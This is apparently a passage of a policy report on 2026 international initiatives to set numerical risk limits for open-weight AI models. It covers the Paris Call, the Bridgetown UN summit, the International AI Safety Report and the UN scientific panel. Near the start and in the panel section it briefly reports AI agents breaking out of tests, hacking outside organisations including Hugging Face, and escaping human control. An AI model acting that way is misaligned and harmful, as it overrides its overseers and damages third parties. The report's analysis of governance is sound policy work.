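Political interest revived in 2026 as AI agents broke out of tests and hacked outside organisations. Finland and Norway launched a call on 21 September. In the text published by Finland's president, they ask companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds".

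The leaders did not mention open weights. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting. If a closed model crossed it first, the threshold could work like NTIA's leading indicators, provided that governments agreed on a response before an open model caught up. The meeting may be of little use if people have already downloaded the model.

The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that France and Britain, like the United States and China, were missing from the first list. The countries with most of the leading developers had therefore stayed out.

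### The Paris Call

France launched its own initiative on 9 November, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies could sign too (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). Governments, developers and researchers committed to a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models. The framework would draw on an existing international network for AI measurement and evaluation. Tests would concentrate on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository.

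This could give governments the comparable results that a shared numerical limit would need, although test scores alone would not tell them the risk.

Developers also promised to have ways of interrupting their systems, but they could not interrupt copies of published weights. The promise of independent evaluation is more useful for open models if the evaluation comes before release.

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the first signatories. The reported commitments do not require Hugging Face to host only models that have passed a common evaluation. If it agreed to that restriction, it could influence developers whose governments had not signed.

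The US treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, but neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The commitments are voluntary. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau agrees with their content but expects them to fail unless regulators follow up.

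Both calls remained open to new signatures, so the counts depend on the date. The counts from just before the Bridgetown summit come from Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, and the last count comes from President Emmanuel Macron.

| Date | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission | Not yet launched |
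| 9 November 2026 | No count reported | 6 states and 10 companies |
| Just before 23 November 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission | 17 states and 10 developers |
| 23 November 2026 | No count reported | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders |

### The Bridgetown summit

The United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

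The framework described in Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put all this into practice. The list does not include an agreed maximum risk.

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained the idea before the summit in an interview with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, who published it in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Gill said countries would make different choices rather than adopt uniform global regulation, but would share an understanding of the main risks and how to assess them. He also raised the question of what to do about risks that remain after precautions, and suggested insurance or stronger national defences. A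 numerical limit would set how much risk should remain, which is an earlier question.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked whether her government should have an off switch for foreign AI models in an emergency. She said yes, and that she wanted it to be a condition of sale. A small country might get such a term from a company that sells access to a closed model, but when people download free weights, there is no sale to attach the condition to.

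### No agreed number so far

All of these initiatives fail the first of the four tests because they contain no numerical limit. The Seoul ministers came closest to passing the second, since they wanted thresholds for a "level of risk", but they left the likelihood and severity undefined. The Call for Control refers to capability instead. Both texts are broad enough to cover open-weight models.

Governments endorsed the Seoul statement and both 2026 calls, so a figure in any of them would have had official standing that the companies' own thresholds lack.

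### Why governments want different things

Countries benefit differently from open release. China gains users, influence and help from outside developers. American AI companies earn much of their income from closed models, though American businesses also build on open ones. Open weights give countries without a leading developer some independence.

In June 2026, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took the models offline to comply. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that at a G7 summit days later, Macron called the American response "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for France's own AI industry. A foreign government cannot withdraw weights that a company in Paris or Nairobi has already downloaded. This permanence makes a dangerous release so serious, but it also gives other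 countries a reason to want open models.

Governments also differ in how much risk they tolerate, as their limits for other industries show. A country's limit for chemical plants mostly affects that country, but published weights are available everywhere, so the country with the loosest limit would largely determine the risk for the others. A stricter country could forbid its businesses to use a model but could do little about criminals abroad who use it to attack those businesses.

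### Would a country keep to a limit?

An example with invented figures shows when an agreement might hold. Two countries each have a developer ready to publish a similar open-weight model. Publishing is worth $30 million to the developer's own country. The first release adds $100 million in expected harm, half of it in each country. Because attackers then already have an equivalent model, a second release adds only $5 million, also split equally. The table shows the net result for country A.

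| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | $0 | −$50 million |
| **A publishes** | −$20 million | −$22.5 million |

If B publishes, A does better by publishing too, because withholding would spare A only $2.5 million in harm and cost it $30 million in benefits. This is why one country's limit fails when another country ignores it. But if B withholds, A does best by withholding as well, so both countries would have a reason to keep an agreement as long as each trusted the other to keep it.

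The result changes if most of the harm falls on other countries. Suppose A suffers only a tenth of it. Publishing alone would now bring A $30 million in benefits and $10 million in harm, so A would publish even if B did not. To stop A, the rest of the world would have to make publishing more expensive for it. Macron suggested one way at Bridgetown when he argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. In the example, A would be better off withholding only if publishing meant losing more than $20 million in trade.

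Which version is more realistic probably depends on the danger. An engineered pandemic could reach the country that published the model, which gives every government a reason to want a limit. Cybercrime may do more harm to countries with weak defences. Gill cited World Bank figures showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree on a limit for biological risk than on one for hacking, even though the probability of a biological attack is harder to estimate.

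### Checking that others comply

Each government would need to know that the others were applying the limit properly. Publishing weights is a public act, so a breach would be easy to notice. But effective checks would have to come before release, when a developer may not want foreign officials examining its model.

Governments would also need to agree on the tests. British and American testers reached similar conclusions about the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which suggests that allies can already measure some capabilities consistently. A limit on risk would require governments to agree also on the number of likely attackers. Much of the evidence about attackers is secret intelligence, which rival governments would be reluctant to share. Capability thresholds avoid this problem, which may be one reason the leaders chose them for the Call for Control.

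### The case for an agreement

Governments still have a reason to seek an agreement despite these obstacles. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore justified signing the Call for Control by arguing that risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, The Straits Times reports. A government that acts alone bears the burden of restricting its developers and may get little protection in return.

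Agreement among countries on how to test systems and measure risk would also benefit developers, because a company that publishes worldwide could prepare one assessment instead of a different one for each government. Guterres has argued that with such agreement "safety travels with the technology", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026).

An agreement would not need all 193 UN members at first, because only a few countries have developers near the frontier. A limit agreed by the United States and China would cover most of the strongest open models, and adding France could extend it to Mistral. On 20 September, the day before the Call for Control, senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety. The two rivals might find it easier to agree privately on a few capability tests than to publicly defend a number of acceptable deaths.

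The wider group has three meetings planned for 2027: a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May, the next AI summit in Switzerland in June, and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. If open models stay about four months behind closed ones, models with the hacking abilities of today's best closed models could be available to download before the New York meeting.

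## Could the International AI Safety Report publish a threshold?

Governments that can't agree on a numerical limit could ask scientists to propose one. The International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel that the United Nations created in 2025 already assess AI risks for governments. Neither has published a limit on risk, and neither is supposed to prescribe policies, but both could still provide much of the scientific work that a limit would require.

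### Who controls the text

The Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where world leaders asked for a shared body of evidence about advanced AI. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The first edition came out in January 2025, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026.

Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the Report, and he and the other writers decide what goes into it. They send drafts to outside specialists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The advisers give only technical feedback, which the writers incorporate where they think it appropriate. A government therefore cannot veto a finding, but it does not have to accept it. According to a disclaimer, the Report does not necessarily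 represent the views of the governments that supported it.

The International AI Safety Report also makes no policy recommendations. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that AI was advancing much faster than the ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

The second edition lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, including China, India, France and Britain, along with the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The United States nominated someone for the first edition but is not listed for the second. Although American researchers helped write the second edition and American companies reviewed drafts, a threshold in the Report would lack the support of the government with the most influence over the leading closed-model developers.

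Plans for a third edition are unclear. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that Bengio pledged continued support for such assessments at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but its summary of the session gives no date for the next one. Both editions so far appeared shortly before an AI summit, so a third might appear before the Swiss summit in June 2027.

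### Open weights in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues describe the main policy problem as keeping the benefits of open weights while managing risks that closed models don't pose to the same degree. They present marginal risk as one way to judge a release but call it complex in practice, because a model's effect on later harm depends on how and where people use it. They also warn, as Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did, that small increases can add up to a large rise in total risk.

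The International AI Safety Report doesn't estimate how large that rise has been or propose a cap on it. It comes close to a recommendation in one sentence, which says that developers need to assess an open-weight model's risks before publishing it if they are to prevent a catastrophe. Its writers evidently consider this conditional advice compatible with their neutral role, perhaps because hardly anyone would dispute the goal.

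The International AI Safety Report defines a risk threshold more broadly than the four tests do. Its definition covers any limit, in words or numbers, that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers a response. The report says developers determine these limits from a mixture of capability, impact, computation, reach and other factors. A future edition could therefore publish a "risk threshold" that limits only a model's test score.

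Bengio and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies. Most define their levels in words, but xAI and the coding company Magic use benchmark scores, which measure capability. Unlike operators in aviation or nuclear power, the companies typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Bengio and colleagues also found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. They add that acceptable thresholds may vary with a region's institutions, culture and politics.

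The International AI Safety Report lists gaps in the evidence that a numerical limit would need. Researchers lack good ways to measure how severe and widespread the emerging risks are, and when they might materialise. Researchers also don't know how well safeguards work outside the laboratory, including methods for making open models resistant to tampering. Governments have little information about how developers test their models.

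The Report's interim update of November 2025, on technical safeguards and risk management, reported that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least 12. It described what developers were doing and did not propose a common limit for them.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The members serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments. They must produce an annual summary of the science that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", along with shorter briefs on specific topics. The Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the panel's scope, so the panel could estimate the risk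 that a terrorist group misuses an open model, but not the risk that an army does.

The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, three months after its first meeting. The report does not call for shared risk thresholds. In the passage that comes closest, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) observes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their internal risk thresholds, but that they define these thresholds themselves, "without standardized evaluation or external verification". The report identifies this as a problem but does not propose that governments set the thresholds instead.

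Elsewhere the panel argues that quick international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and between countries. On open-source AI, it sees a role for the UN in coordinating global standards, including "harmonized safety benchmarks". But two governments can use the same benchmark and disagree about what score is too high. The panel also writes that nobody yet understands how much AI raises the risk that private groups will deliberately cause a pandemic. A limit on biological risk would depend on an estimate of that increase.

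The panel's first brief, released on 21 September, concerned the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members examined how agents can escape human control and how other industries manage dangerous systems. They pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. The release doesn't mention aviation's numerical limits or open weights. The panel also plans a brief on the effectiveness of different instruments for governing AI, which may be more relevant.

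Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, reports that the co-chairs see the July report as a common baseline of evidence for all governments, not only the few whose countries develop AI. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. It will inform the UN dialogue on AI governance in New York that May, according to the panel's page on its *Preliminary Report*.

### Two precedents: climate and radiation

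Scientists have helped governments set international limits before, in two quite different ways.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses research on climate change. It has never recommended a maximum temperature, leaving that choice to governments. They adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C at a UN conference in Cancún in 2010. In Paris in 2015, they strengthened it to "well below" 2°C, promised to try for 1.5°C, and invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The IPCC's 2018 special report compared the two levels. It projected that warm-water coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C.

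The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) does recommend limits. It is an independent body of specialists that grew out of a 1928 congress of radiologists, and no treaty gives it any power. Its 1990 recommendations show how it derives a limit from evidence. The commission used studies of atomic bomb survivors to estimate that each sievert of radiation, the standard unit of dose, gives an adult worker about a 4% chance of a fatal cancer. The previous limit for workers was 0.05 sieverts a year. Someone who received that dose every year from age 18 to 65 would accumulate 47 × 0.05 = 2.35 sieverts, for a risk of about 9%. At 0.02 sieverts a year, the total would be 0.94 sieverts and the risk about 4%.

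The commission judged the first risk too high and the second just tolerable, and recommended an average limit of 0.02 sieverts a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) included this limit in its safety standards in 1996, and the European Union made it binding on its members. The United States kept the old limit of 0.05 sieverts for workers, so even a very successful recommendation did not produce the same law everywhere.

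In both cases governments adopted a limit on something they could measure. Workers wear badges that record their dose, and weather stations record temperature. The risk estimates show why a given dose or temperature is too high. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on a capability test score, justified by an estimate of harm. Radiation scientists learned how cancer rates rose with dose by following tens of thousands of survivors for decades, but nobody has comparable data on how attacks increase with a model's test scores.

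The two AI groups have mandates similar to that of the IPCC, which also describes its work as relevant to policy without prescribing it. But they work more like the ICRP. No government approves the text of the AI Safety Report or the UN panel's report, whereas government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. That process is slow, but it makes the findings hard for those governments to disown later.

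The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that scientific bodies must balance credibility with political legitimacy to succeed and keep their authority. The AI groups are independent but have little official endorsement. The ICRP also had little official power, but it earned its authority over decades in a field where doctors and employers wanted a usable number. A group that published a contested AI limit in its second or third year could not count on the same deference.

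### Four things the scientists could publish

**A method** would be the easiest thing for the report to publish. The scientists could specify which harms to count, over what period, against what baseline, and how to report uncertainty. The 2026 edition already lists dozens of techniques, including probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear analysts use. But it doesn't choose among them, so two developers could use different techniques from the same table and get results that can't be compared.

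To fix that, the International AI Safety Report would have to make some choices, such as whether to count the harm from attackers who could have got the same help from another AI model. In the earlier example, counting it doubled the estimate from $75 million to $150 million. The report could stay neutral by asking developers to give both figures. Such a method could influence companies without any new law, because the EU's code of practice requires them to use methods that are at least state of the art. If a worldwide group of experts described one method as the best available, the AI Office could reasonably ask a company why it had used another.

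**A range of risk estimates** would also fit the present mandates. The 2026 edition already contains forecasts of AI capabilities, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and OECD scenarios ranging from stagnation to faster progress. Estimating harm would be similar work, but with poorer data. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who led the attempt described earlier to model cyberattacks, is one of the Report's chapter leads, so the team includes someone who knows how difficult such estimates are.

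The range of expert estimates would be wide, but some governments could still use it to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose experts put the yearly chance that open models contribute to a particular disaster at between one in a million and one in 1,000. A government willing to accept one in 100 would know that the risk was within its limit, but one that wanted less than one in 100,000 couldn't tell.

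An annual report is poorly suited to judging single releases. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, and by the following August developers had published open models far better at hacking than any available at that cutoff. When the report's writers introduced their first interim update, they said in Transformer that the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

But an annual report would be a good place to track the total risk from all open models since a fixed date. Each developer assesses only its own releases, so nobody is currently responsible for adding up the increases in risk. A yearly estimate would show whether the compounding that Bengio and colleagues warn about is happening.

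**A table of consequences** would show the benefits and drawbacks of different limits, much as the IPCC compared 1.5°C of warming with 2°C. In an invented example, developers plan to publish ten open-weight models next year. Scientists estimate that five of them would each raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by one in a million, three by one in 100,000 and two by one in 10,000. For simplicity, the increases add up, and nobody else publishes an equivalent of a withheld model.

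| Highest increase allowed per release | Models published | Total increase in the yearly chance | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.000235 | 0.235 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 0.000035 | 0.035 |
| 1 in a million | 5 | 0.000005 | 0.005 |

Moving from the first limit to the second removes 85% of the added risk and blocks two models. Moving to the third blocks three more models but removes only another 13% of the original risk. The second limit looks like a good compromise, though the table doesn't prove it. A government that cared only about expected deaths might allow all ten models, since the two most dangerous together account for one expected death every five years. One especially worried about disasters might choose the strictest limit, particularly if it suspected the estimates were ten times too low.

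**A recommended limit** would mean choosing a row. The current mandates don't allow this, because the International AI Safety Report commits to making no specific policy recommendations and the UN panel must not be prescriptive.

The four possible outputs compare as follows:

| Output | Fits the present mandates? | Would it pass the four tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Yes | No, it contains no limit |
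| Range of risk estimates | Yes | No, it measures risk without limiting it |
| Table of consequences | Probably, especially if governments ask for it | Not until a government or international body adopts one of the limits |
| Recommended limit | No | Not until a government or international body adopts it |

The two groups' publications so far fail the first test because they discuss open weights and risk without giving a number for how much risk is acceptable. Even if the Report gave a number, it would fail the fourth test because its writers don't speak for any government. A recommendation from the UN panel would have more standing, but the panel's members are independent experts, and the General Assembly or a national government would still have to adopt the recommendation.

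### Is acceptable risk a scientific question?

The main objection to a recommended limit is that science can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Scientists might estimate, for example, that a release would raise the chance of an attack by one in 100,000. Whether cheaper research and more competition justify that risk depends on how people weigh those benefits against lives, and on who would benefit and who would be attacked. Forty experts have no better claim to decide this than anyone else. If they recommended a limit, governments that disliked it might also start to distrust the evidence behind it.

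The radiation commission's experience is a partial answer. Its members made a value judgment when they decided that a 4% lifetime risk was tolerable for workers and 9% was not. But they published the estimates along with the judgment, so others could tell the two apart. A government could accept the science and still choose a different limit, as the United States in effect did.

Experts can also give conditional advice, in which the government decides how strict to be and the experts work out the limit. For example, they could tell a government that if it wants to treat AI attacks as strictly as the Dutch curve treated accidents at chemical plants, the limit for an attack that kills 1,000 people is one in a billion per year. Such advice has the same form as the sentence about testing open models before release, so it would probably be acceptable in the Report. However, the experts would have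 a lot of influence over the limit if they chose which industry to compare AI with. They could reduce that influence by presenting several comparisons or letting governments choose them.

Uncertainty is a more serious obstacle than values. In September, Bengio distinguished between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, which experts disagree about, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Radiation scientists also extrapolated, because they observed cancers mostly at high doses and assumed that the risk falls in proportion at lower doses, where any effect is too small to detect reliably. But they started from deaths they had counted. For a biological attack with an open model, almost the whole estimate would be extrapolation. A limit based on it would reflect the experts' caution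 more than their knowledge, and they would need to say so.

### What would have to change

The AI Safety Report has the fewest formal obstacles. Its writers control the text, so they could drop their rule against recommendations. But the governments that nominate its advisers and pay for its secretariat support a neutral assessment. Some might withdraw if the report began to recommend limits on an industry they want to promote. The United States has already stopped nominating an adviser. Speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair, Bengio told Transformer that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest, and compared it to managing nuclear risks.

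The UN panel would need new instructions from governments. Its members have written that they stand "ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", and the General Assembly could change the panel's mandate to ask for a recommended limit. That would probably be divisive because countries benefit so differently from open weights. The Assembly could more easily ask for a table comparing the consequences of limits chosen by governments, which the panel could produce without recommending one.

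The panel would also need better data, including developers' unpublished test results and governments' estimates of how many groups might attempt an attack. Secretary-General Guterres has encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Their involvement might help the panel get the test results. Intelligence on attackers would be harder to get, since the panel's 40 members come from countries including the United States, China and Russia.

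Governments could instead leave both groups as they are and create a separate body to recommend limits. Radiation protection is divided in a similar way. A UN scientific committee estimates the effects of radiation, the ICRP recommends limits, and the IAEA writes standards that governments can adopt. The AI groups could then keep their reputation for neutrality, and governments could reject a recommended limit without rejecting the evidence. However, the new body would still depend on the same weak estimates.

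None of this is likely to happen quickly. Governments could request a table of consequences at the New York dialogue in May 2027, but the panel's first full report is due for the same meeting, so the answer would come in 2028 at the earliest. The IPCC, which had far better data, took almost three years to answer the request governments made in Paris.
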